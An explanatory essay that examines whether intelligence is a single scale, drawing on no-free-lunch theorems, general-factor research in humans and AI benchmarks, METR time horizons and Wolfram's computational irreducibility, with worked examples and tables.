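*V* is the agent's expected score in an environment, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces that environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. This measure is a single scale because it gives every agent a number. But *K* depends on the programming language. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, concede that simplicity measured this way can express almost any preference, so the weights are still a matter of choice.

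Hoel argues that nobody could build a machine with a very high score. He compares such a machine to a "superorganism" fitter in every environment than the species that live there. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria of deep-sea vents, multiply faster than any microbe and hunt better than a pack of orcas. One can define such a creature, but evolution could never produce it, because a mutation that helps in one environment usually hurts in others. He thinks no single brain or network will play perfect Go, move with agility, bluff at poker, factor huge numbers and plan world domination. A generalist that did fairly well at all of these would lose to specialists.

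The superorganism has to beat every species in that species' own niche, whereas a dangerous machine would only have to beat humans at the tasks that bring power. In *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, the blogger Kaura answers Hoel with the example of the tardigrade, a microscopic animal that survives conditions no person could. People can still clear tardigrades from a square kilometer if they want to, and tardigrades cannot do the same to people.

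Hoel has since made some concessions. His 2017 evidence included the difficulty of getting a network trained on one task to do well at another, and a study in which no game-playing program did well across a set of computer games. In a later note, he accepts that single agents now do very well at multiple tasks and expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, but he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

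### The theorems behind the name

Hoel named his principle after a set of mathematical results. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) studied algorithms that search a finite space for good values by examining one point after another. They proved that all such algorithms perform equally well on average across every possible way of assigning values to points.

A small search problem makes the result easy to check. Three boxes stand in a row. Each either holds a prize or is empty, and a searcher may open two. Two methods both start with the left box. The "neighbor" method then opens the middle box if the left one held a prize and the right box if it didn't. The "contrary" method does the opposite. In the table, 1 means a prize and 0 means an empty box.

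| Boxes (left, middle, right) | Prizes found by neighbor | Prizes found by contrary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 1 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

Each method finds one prize on average, and so does opening two boxes at random. Whatever the left box contains, four arrangements remain possible. The middle and right boxes each hold a prize in two of them, so opening the left box doesn't help in choosing which box to open next.

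The general theorem states that, for any two algorithms *a*₁ and *a*₂,

Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂),

where the sum runs over every possible assignment *f* of values to places, *m* is the number of different places examined, and *d* is the sequence of values found. Wolpert and Macready count only looks, so the theorem has no bearing on how long an algorithm takes to compute its next move.

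Learning from examples has the same difficulty. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an unknown rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in that range. The rule turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it also turns 0 into 0. But 19^16 rules (about 288 quintillion) fit the three examples, and exactly one in 19 of them turns 0 into 0.

### Why the theorems do not settle the matter

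Now suppose prizes tend to lie together, so that the row never changes more than once between full and empty. That excludes 0 1 0 and 1 0 1. Over the six remaining arrangements, the neighbor method finds seven prizes and the contrary method finds five. The contrary method would make up the difference on the two excluded arrangements, but those never occur.

Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all algorithms tie on a set of equally likely problems exactly when the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if, for every arrangement of values it contains, it also contains every reshuffling of them. The six arrangements fail this condition because they include 0 0 1 but not 0 1 0. With three boxes, only 15 of the 255 possible sets of arrangements meet it, and with four boxes only 31 of 65,535 do. Igel and Toussaint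 add that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy it.

Wolpert and Macready wrote that the problems a practitioner faces "will not have a flat prior", meaning that some problems are more likely than others. Hoel doesn't rely on their proof, because he recognizes that it covers all possibilities without weighing how likely each one is. A reader of his essay on The Intrinsic Perspective noted that people are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems despite the theorems. Averaged over all possible problems, a person, a lizard and a random guesser would tie, so if that tie ruled out superhuman machines, it would also rule out human intelligence.

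But structure in the world helps only an algorithm that matches it, as Wolpert, who co-wrote the 1997 proof, points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). If prizes tended to lie far apart, the opposite method would win. An algorithm's expected performance is its average across problems, weighted by how likely each problem is. A general learner therefore needs a built-in bias that suits the world, and it is an empirical question whether one bias can suit most of the problems people care about.

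Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, present evidence that a single learner with a bias toward simplicity can do well in many fields. They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Fewer than one in 500,000 random strings can be compressed by even 20 bits, whereas real data can usually be compressed a great deal. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for vision. The networks still learned to predict, though the tables had no spatial structure. The language model GPT-3 also favored simple number sequences over complex ones, and its larger versions did so more strongly. These experiments don't show that such a learner would do best in any field.

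Ebtekar and colleagues examine how much a specialist could outperform Solomonoff induction, an ideal general learner that considers every possible program as an explanation of its data and gives shorter programs more weight. If this learner has access to all existing information, another predictor can beat it only to the extent that the predictor's own code contains extra information about the data. The specialist's only advantage is therefore knowledge, and a generalist with the same knowledge would lose nothing by being general. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and real machines have limited computing power, so the result leaves room for trade-offs caused by that limit.

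### Limits that belong to bodies

Without the theorems, Hoel's principle depends on what we know about living things. Kaura accepts that trade-offs limit human thought but argues that most of them come from our being animals. Brains need energy and give off heat. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal of a mother who walks upright. Neurons cannot shrink much further without misfiring at random, and long connections between distant regions are slow and use a lot of energy.

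| Constraint | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Power | About 20 watts, a fifth of what the body uses at rest | Up to 700 watts for one Nvidia H100 chip, and a data center can hold many thousands of chips |
| Size | About 1.35 liters | As large as a building, or several |
| Signal speed | 100 meters a second at most | About 200,000 kilometers a second in optical fiber |
| Sharing thoughts | About 40 bits a second in speech | Billions of bits a second over ordinary network links |

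At 100 meters a second, a signal takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimeters wide. In the same time, a signal in optical fiber travels 300 kilometers. A machine could therefore spread across a small country before its internal delays matched those of a brain. A brain does remarkable things with 20 watts, but these figures suggest that food and anatomy had a lot to do with where human intelligence stopped increasing. The size at which a head becomes too big to be born is unlikely to also be the limit of intelligence.

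Evolution also constrained the human mind. Natural selection favored people who had surviving children while living in groups, and Kaura observes that being likeable can serve that end better than reasoning well. An engineer can leave out much of what a body and a social life require and use the resources for something else. Kaura also argues that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, and so rejects the picture in an earlier version of Hoel's essay of mental abilities as sliders, where raising one mostly lowers the others.

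We can answer Kelly's question about the limit for at least one ability, chess. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) remark that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human player ever, is no good at chess by the standard of computers. They use this to show how narrow people are, but it also shows that the human maximum can be well short of what is possible. Intelligence can be finite without its limit being close to the human level. The reader who brought up lizards also pointed out that speed has a limit, the speed of light, which leaves plenty of room for machines faster than people. Light is about 24 million times as fast as the fastest sprinter. Nobody knows how much better than people a mind could be at many things at once, but neither Kelly nor Hoel gives a reason to think that people are already at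 the limit.

### What a machine would still have to trade

Machines also have trade-offs. A chip working on one problem is unavailable for another, and a more careful answer takes longer. Training one network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, which researchers call negative transfer. A commenter on Kaura's post noted that data impose a limit too. In the simplest case, halving the error in an estimated average takes four times as many measurements, regardless of the statistician's skill.

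These are mostly resource constraints, which a mind with enough resources can overcome. Suppose that performance at a task depends only on the resources devoted to it. A human expert devotes *H* to one task, while a machine divides *G* equally among *n* tasks. The machine beats every expert if *G*/*n* is greater than *H*, so for 100 tasks it needs just over 100 times one expert's resources. A specialized machine that spent all of *G* on a single task would beat the generalist there, as Kelly says. But his maxim compares minds with equal resources, and a machine need not be limited to the resources of a human.

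The model is crude, since people and machines turn resources into skill at different rates, and tasks that share skills would need fewer than *n* separate budgets. Goldfeder and colleagues use similar reasoning but go further, concluding that energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. That is a fair objection to a machine that can do literally anything, but a machine that does everything people do would need to handle only a finite number of tasks.

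Software can also avoid some trade-offs by switching between methods. Adding a protein program to a computer that plays chess uses some disk space but doesn't make it worse at chess. Kaura expects an AI to turn thinking styles on and off in this way, whereas a person whose good memory gets in the way of creativity can't turn it off. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that one system could fold laundry and also match a specialist at folding proteins, unless it sends each job to a different part of itself. Dominance compares only performance, so such a collection of specialists would count as one very able generalist.

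### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

One of the paper's four authors is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta after 12 years to start his own company. He had long disliked the term "artificial general intelligence". In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called it a misnomer because human intelligence is "quite specialized". He put this more bluntly in *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, dated 15 December 2025.

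Yann LeCun said on the podcast that "There is no such thing as general intelligence," according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people only seem general to themselves. He said "We suck" at chess because we lack the memory to explore the tree of possible moves. The podcast's description quotes a phrase much like the headline's "complete BS", but about the plan to reach superintelligence by training language models further.

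Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X later that month that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, means doing well across all computable environments. Hassabis used "general intelligence" to mean an architecture that could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He considers human brains and today's large AI models approximately general in this sense. He conceded that the no-free-lunch theorem forces any finite system to specialize to some degree. He also found it amazing that people could invent chess at all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

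Goldfeder and colleagues responded in February 2026 that people are neither universal nor general. They wrote that even if a brain could in principle compute anything, finite memory, time and attention confine it to a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right that the fraction is tiny, since writing down an arbitrary rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of 60 yes-or-no inputs takes 2^60 bits, more than 1,000 times the number of synapses in a brain. But nearly all such rules are patternless, and no machine could learn them either. Hassabis's definition has the opposite fault of being too generous, because unlimited time and memory remove the constraints that separate able minds from feeble ones. Kelly made the same complaint about universal computation in 2017. The generality that matters for the argument about danger lies between these extremes and is competence across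 the problems people care about, within the time they have.

LeCun and his co-authors attack the idea of general intelligence, but the goal they propose for the field is much less reassuring than that attack suggests. They call it "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and could also learn useful tasks that we cannot do. Building such a system would complete the first step of the argument for danger, whether or not anyone called the result general. LeCun's reassurance rests instead on a claim about goals. He told the podcast that being intelligent does not make something want to dominate.

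### Specialists and general models in 2026

Neither specialized nor general systems lead at every task in 2026. Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of a winning specialist is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that greatly improved the prediction of protein structures, which is still done largely by specialized systems. But the programs AlphaFold overtook were also specialists, so the example shows how much a well-designed specialist can gain without comparing one with a general model.

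In mathematics, a general model has outscored systems built for the subject. In 2024 two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. In 2025 a version of Gemini, the company's general model, scored 35, enough for gold. The problems differed between the two years, but Gemini also worked directly from the ordinary wording, whereas people had to translate the 2024 problems into formal language first. Such results are part of the case that general AI has already arrived. Erika Johnson, describing that case for the University of California, reports that it requires expert-level results such as olympiad gold but not mastery of everything, since no individual person can do every cognitive task.

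Goldblum and colleagues see a long trend of one type of neural network taking over vision and language tasks that used to need separate, hand-designed methods. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that methods which exploit more computing power tend to beat methods built on expert knowledge. They argue only that even a system that needs no built-in knowledge of proteins will do better on protein problems if it specializes in them.

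A general system can use specialists even where they outperform it. Hoel expected specialists to outcompete any generalist, but Kaura replies that they would stop being effective rivals once a generalist could use their results better than people can. A commenter on Kaura's post argued, much as Hanson had, that if a mind has to be a complex assembly of partly specialized systems, many different AIs will advance together and none will suddenly leap ahead. The commenter granted that these AIs would still overtake people, though more slowly.

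## What test scores show about whether AI ability has one scale

If a mind is a bundle of separate abilities, as Kelly and Hoel believe, a high score on one test may not predict scores on the others well. Psychologists have checked this in people for more than a century. Researchers now test AI models on enough benchmarks (standard tests with published scores) to check it in machines too.

### The general factor and multiple intelligences

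In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks in classics, French, English and mathematics with how well they could tell musical pitches apart. Children who did well at one of these tended to do well at the rest. Spearman explained this by proposing that each score depends on a general ability, *g*, and an ability specific to that test. Psychologists use the term "general factor" for the statistical quantity that accounts for much of the correlation between different tests.

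The correlations have held up very well. The American psychologist John Carroll reanalyzed more than 460 sets of test data for a 1993 book and found a hierarchy, with a general factor at the top and broad abilities such as memory and visual perception below it. In a typical set of tests, the general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance, a measure of how much scores differ between people. That is a large share for one factor, but narrower abilities and chance account for the rest. Psychologists still disagree about what produces the general factor.

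The best-known rival view comes from the Harvard psychologist Howard Gardner. In *Frames of Mind* (1983), he proposed seven fairly independent intelligences: linguistic, logical, spatial, musical, bodily and two personal ones, for understanding oneself and other people. He later added an eighth, for recognizing plants, animals and other things in nature. Teachers embraced the theory, but test data have given it little support. In 2006, Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 adults two tests for each of the eight intelligences. Scores on the language, logic and spatial tests shared a large general factor, which was much weaker in the musical and bodily tests. Gardner objected that such tests do not capture what he means by an intelligence. On this evidence, he was wrong that most intellectual abilities are independent, but closer to right about music and movement.

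### How large a factor the correlations imply

Simple algebra connects the correlations to the size of the factor. Take *d* tests, put every test on a scale where its variance is 1, and suppose that every pair correlates at *r*. The total variance is then *d*. The largest factor is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most, given that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Since the tests are interchangeable and *r* is positive, all the weights are equal, at 1/√*d*. The tests' own variances add up to 1 in this sum, and the correlations between them add (*d* − 1)*r*. The factor's share of the total variance is therefore

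(1 + (*d* − 1)*r*) / *d*.

For 10 tests that correlate at 0.7, the share is 7.3/10, or 73%. The remaining nine factors account for 3% each.

| Correlation between each pair of tests | Share of the largest factor, 10 tests | Share of the largest factor, 40 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 51% |
| 0.7 | 73% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 90% |

As the number of tests grows, the share approaches *r*. A general factor can therefore be large even across many abilities, as long as those abilities are correlated.

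But a large factor does not prove that one ability lies behind the scores, as the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916. Suppose there are thousands of tiny abilities, all independent and equally important, and each test draws on a random 70% of them. Any two tests then share about 70% of the abilities they draw on, so their scores correlate at about 0.7. Ten such tests would produce the 73% factor in the table, even though nothing in the mind corresponds to it.

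### Factors among AI models

Two early studies of language models came to opposite conclusions. David Ilić's *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023) analyzed 1,232 models on one public leaderboard and 88 on another, and found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variance. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), by Ryan Burnell and colleagues, analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling, described the models better than one. These models were far weaker than today's, and many entries on the larger leaderboard were variants of the same few systems.

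The research group Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one "general capability" number. The method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), places models and benchmarks on the same numerical scale. A model with capability *C* has an expected score on a benchmark of

1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))),

where *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is how steeply scores rise with capability. A computer picks the values that best fit the known scores. Epoch AI set the units so that the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, the first would be expected to get 27% and the second 73%.

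This procedure gives every model a number whether or not models have anything like a general ability. The evidence for a single scale is how well that number predicts the separate scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a very good fit across 39 benchmarks. The post also describes a second check that does not assume one dimension. Using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, it looks for the weighted sums of scores, called components, that capture the most variance. The first component captures about half. Its main weights are all between 0.19 and 0.30, so it is close to a plain average of tests as different as science questions, programming and games. The second component is barely larger than one would expect from random data, and the rest look like noise.

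One weakness of this check is that most models have not taken most tests. Epoch AI filled in each missing score using the five most similar cases, which may make the scores look more orderly than they are.

The pairwise correlations suggest an even larger factor. Epoch AI compared about 15 benchmarks that had enough models in common and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Rank correlation measures how closely two tests agree on the order of the models. The median was 0.79 for tests of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests of different kinds. If every pair of 15 tests had a correlation of 0.73, the largest factor would account for 75% of the variance, compared with half in the other analysis. The two analyses used different benchmarks and different statistics, so neither figure is strong evidence on its own.

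A more serious problem is that newer models are better at nearly everything. Among pupils aged 5 to 16, height, vocabulary and running speed correlate strongly because all three rise with age. IQ tests avoid this problem by comparing people with others of the same age, but benchmark studies usually pool models released years apart. Suppose each score is the sum of a part that depends only on the release date, with variance *v*, and an independent part with variance 1. Two tests then correlate at *v*/(1 + *v*), which is 0.7 when *v* is 7/3. Progress over time could therefore produce the whole 73% factor even if scores on different tests were unrelated among models of the same age. Epoch AI acknowledges this effect and cites one benchmark whose models run from 2019 to 2025. Correlations among models released within a few months of each other would be much better evidence, but they are harder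 to obtain because few such models have been run on the same tests.

### One ability or many investments

A model's score on Epoch AI's weak second component rises if it does well on benchmarks that involve carrying out tasks with software tools, and falls if it does well on tests of vision or very hard mathematics. The five lowest-scoring models are all from OpenAI and the five highest are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the title refers to "Claudiness."

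The post considers two explanations of the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but developers improve each one because customers want models that do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic worked hard on programming and the resulting models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

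This is a commercial version of Thomson's objection to Spearman. In the deep world, forecasters could expect progress on the tests that developers aim at to carry over to tasks that nobody trained for. In the contingent world they could not, though well-funded companies could still raise every score by paying to improve each one in turn. When Epoch AI looked for signs that progress had sped up, it found them mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and training by trial and error works best. That also fits the contingent world, but both accounts are probably partly true. Early language models overtook many specialized systems after training on little more than ordinary web text, which is hard to explain if companies have to pay to develop each ability separately.

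### Why a factor among models need not rank them against people

A factor describes the group it came from. Three invented models and one person make this plain.

| | Science questions | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 30 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 50 | 20 |
| Model 3 | 70 | 30 |
| Person | 40 | 90 |

The two tests correlate perfectly among the models, so one factor accounts for all the variance in the models' scores. Based on the models' pattern, the person's science score would predict a puzzle score of 15, but the person scored 90. Whether the person ranks above Model 3 depends on how the two tests are weighted, as with the invented minds A and B earlier.

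Real tests have produced the same pattern. Most people find the abstract puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark easy but do little better than guess on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models have done well on GPQA and poorly on ARC-AGI. A single index can therefore show which of two models is generally better without settling whether either is smarter than a person. Kelly's essay was about comparing AI with people, so the general factor among models refutes less of it than it might seem to.

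### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build their own account of intelligence on this mismatch. They call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it thinks or acts as we do, and "strange" to the degree that it doesn't. Octopuses are stranger to us than dogs, and AI is stranger than either because it didn't evolve and has no body to feed. They expect strange intelligences to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns that no human shows, even within one subject. For example, the language models they discuss could absorb vast amounts of text but struggled to count. They therefore want to drop the usual sequence from narrow AI to human-level AI to superintelligence, which assumes that a machine has to pass through a humanlike stage.

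A change to a photograph that is too small for people to see can make an image-recognition program mistake one object for another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this reveals only a blind spot, whereas critics often conclude that the program understands nothing. The critics would have a point if all minds could be ranked on one scale, because a mistake that no human would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, would then place the program far below us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that such programs respond consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. People have blind spots too, and nobody treats optical illusions as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

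The same reasoning counts against enthusiasts. Language models can beat the average person on IQ tests, but even if those scores track broader abilities in humans, they may not in machines. Comparisons among models also call for caution, because when two tests correlate at 0.7, scores on one account for only 49% (0.7²) of the variance in the other.

The argument about weights is weaker when it comes to comparing models with each other. Suppose two researchers divide up 10 tests that all correlate at 0.7, and each ranks models by the average of five. They have no test in common, yet their averages correlate at 0.92, since

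25 × 0.7 / (5 + 20 × 0.7) = 17.5/19 ≈ 0.92.

When abilities correlate strongly, the choice of weights matters much less. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this, writing that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that correlations are weak. The weakest part of their case is the claim, drawn from Gardner, that human abilities correlate poorly. But their point still holds wherever correlations are weak, as they are between people and machines, and probably also for abilities that benchmarks seldom cover, such as using one's hands.

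They also predict that a machine is much more likely to be superhuman in some ways and deficient in others than to outperform us at virtually everything. They reason that different designs will leave us with some advantages. That is plausible as long as there are abilities developers don't try to improve, but a difference in design does not guarantee a human advantage on any particular task.

### What a time horizon measures

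METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures progress in a unit anyone can understand: how long a task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt a large set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. AI models then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. For every model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

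log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*.

Here *a* is higher for more capable models, and *b* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success, the left side is zero, so log₂ *t* = *a*/*b*. This value of *t* is the model's 50% time horizon. It was about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster, and a model with a two-hour horizon can't do every two-hour task. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI models on 228 of METR's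 tasks and found the same pattern. For 83% of model-task pairs, every attempt had the same outcome. If human time alone determined a model's chances, the figure would have been about 60%. So a model's ability is uneven even among software tasks that take people the same time.

AI ability varies widely across kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method to areas such as self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. In a note for METR summarizing the results (2026), one of the method's creators wrote that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of the models' poor vision. He put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. People who can complete an hour-long programming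 task can generally make coffee too, so this profile is unlike a human's.

A time horizon measures success on one family of tasks, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, on a scale based on how long the tasks take people, so it is not a measure of intelligence. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judge the work as a whole. In its November 2026 update, METR added tasks that call for judgment. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

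### Whether the gains have been exponential

Kelly wrote in 2017 that he could find no evidence of exponential gains in AI, and in late 2024 he still saw no exponential rise in intelligence. Four months later, METR published its first chart, which showed that the length of tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take people, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That is a little more than threefold growth a year. Over the next nine months the length grew about sixfold by METR's count, or a doubling every three and a half months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. By then METR had added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Newsroom America describes some abilities as still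 growing exponentially.

There is now plenty of evidence of exponential gains in something that matters. These results don't show that Kelly was wrong about the evidence in 2017, though, because the oldest model in the series dates from 2019.

The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. The first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR (2026) later narrowed the range with a larger set of tasks, but had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. Errors of this size could shift the recent doubling time, but they could hardly create a trend that runs from seconds to many hours.

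Whether *intelligence* has grown exponentially depends on the units. In METR's equation, if *b* is the same for all models, the horizon doubles each time *a* rises by the fixed amount *b*, so the horizon grows exponentially exactly when *a* grows linearly. Nguyen and Fithian plotted their own version of *a* and got almost exactly METR's chart. People who agree about every test result would therefore call the progress steady if they think of *a* as the model's ability, or explosive if they think of the horizon as its ability.

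Lewis (2026) generalizes the point in *General capability*. He argues that measuring how fast ability grows requires a scale with equal steps, like the degrees on a thermometer, and that no measure of AI ability, including benchmark scores, has one. Nguyen and Fithian found an example in METR's tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, the time a task takes humans barely affects how hard it is for AI, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that the horizon itself has grown exponentially. Kelly could fairly reply that nobody has shown exponential growth in intelligence, but if Lewis is right, nobody could show that the growth was slow either.

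The length of task a model can finish, called its time horizon, has the advantage of being a real quantity, but it is much shorter outside the benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared horizons that forecasters had calculated from models' scores on Epoch AI's index with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the calculated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Different ways of measuring may explain some of the gap. But the calculation also assumes that a model's score on a general index determines how long a task it can complete. That assumption appears to fail badly in the companies' everyday research, which is messier than any benchmark.

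## Stephen Wolfram's computational irreducibility and what it implies for AI

Unlike the earlier objections, which are about how to compare minds, Wolfram's is about the world in which minds act. He thinks many processes in nature, societies and computers are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can learn how they end without going through them step by step. If he is right, extra intelligence adds less foresight than people who fear superintelligence assume. Wolfram came to this view by running very small programs in the early 1980s, and two of them show what he means.

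### Two rules for a row of cells

A cellular automaton is a set of cells that all update their colors at each step by one fixed rule. In the simplest kind, the cells form a row, each cell is black (1) or white (0), and its next color depends on its own color and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 of these "elementary" rules. Wolfram numbers them by reading the eight outcomes, from the pattern 111 down to 000, as a binary number. The outcomes for rule 30 are 00011110, which is 30 in binary.

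Under rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbors is black. Rule 30 is nearly as short. If a cell's left neighbor is white, the cell turns black when it or its right neighbor is black. If the left neighbor is black, the cell turns black only when it and its right neighbor are both white. From one black cell in an endless white row, the two rules produce these patterns:

| Row | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
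|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |
| 5 | 10100000101 | 11011110111 |
| 6 | 1000100010001 | 1100100001001 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut. Each new cell is the sum of its two neighbors, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. Each entry in Pascal's triangle is also the sum of the two above it, so row *t* of rule 90 is row *t* of the triangle (the binomial coefficients) with each odd number replaced by 1 and each even number by 0. Row 6 of the triangle is 1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6, 1, which becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. These digits fill every second cell, and the cells between them are white.

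An old result in number theory makes the shortcut very fast. Entry *k* of row *t*, counting from 0, is odd exactly when *t*, written in binary, has a 1 in every place where *k* does. Entry 2 (010) of row 6 (110) passes this test, and its value, 15, is odd. To find any cell in row one billion, we only compare two 30-digit binary numbers.

Nobody knows a shortcut like this for the center column of rule 30, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The column looks random, and Mathematica used the rule to generate random integers until version 6.0, according to *Rule 30* in MathWorld, an online encyclopedia hosted by Wolfram's company. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three questions about the column. The questions, also printed in Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram announces 30000 in prizes in Rule 30 contest*, are whether the column ever starts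 to repeat, whether black and white cells occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding the *n*th cell takes at least on the order of *n* steps of work.

All three questions appear to still be open. MathWorld, which cites a talk on rule 30 from August 2026, lists the problems without a solution. The column does not start repeating in its first billion steps, but nobody has proved that it never will. The mathematician Erica Jen came close in 1990 by proving that two adjacent columns cannot both end up repeating, but her proof still allows a single column to do so.

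Even a "yes" to the third question would allow for a method much faster than working out every row. Working out every row up to row *n* means filling in about *n*² cells, which is 10^18 for row one billion. A method that took *n*^1.5 operations would be consistent with a "yes" and would need about 3 × 10^13, some 30,000 times fewer. Whether a process has a shortcut is therefore partly a matter of degree.

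### From equivalence to irreducibility

Wolfram derives irreducibility from a broader claim, his Principle of Computational Equivalence. As Wolfram (2023) describes it in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, all systems that don't behave in obviously simple ways are equivalent in the kinds of computation they can do. These would include a brain, a laptop, a storm and rule 30. To predict what such a system will do without working through its steps, a predictor would have to be more computationally sophisticated than the system. The principle rules this out, so the predictor has to do about as much work as the system itself.

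That last step is weaker than it looks, because the principle is about what systems can compute, while a shortcut is about how fast they can compute it. A computer can add up the whole numbers from 1 to a million one at a time, or it can multiply 1,000,000 by 1,000,001 and halve the result, and it is equally sophisticated either way. The principle is a good reason to doubt that any one method could provide a shortcut for every system, but it leaves open whether a given system has one.

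In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld call the definition of irreducibility "somewhat loose" because it is not always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of machine. They describe Wolfram's claim that most complex-looking rules are irreducible as a hypothesis based on numerical experiments. In an earlier paper, they wrote that they knew of only one elementary rule that anybody had proved irreducible, rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can.

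| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Rule 110 can carry out any computation | Proved |
| No method can work out, for every starting row, what rule 110 will eventually do | Proved |
| A process is irreducible if no method is drastically faster than running it | Definition, and a loose one |
| The center column of rule 30 has no shortcut | Open |
| Most complex-looking rules are irreducible | Conjecture from experiments |
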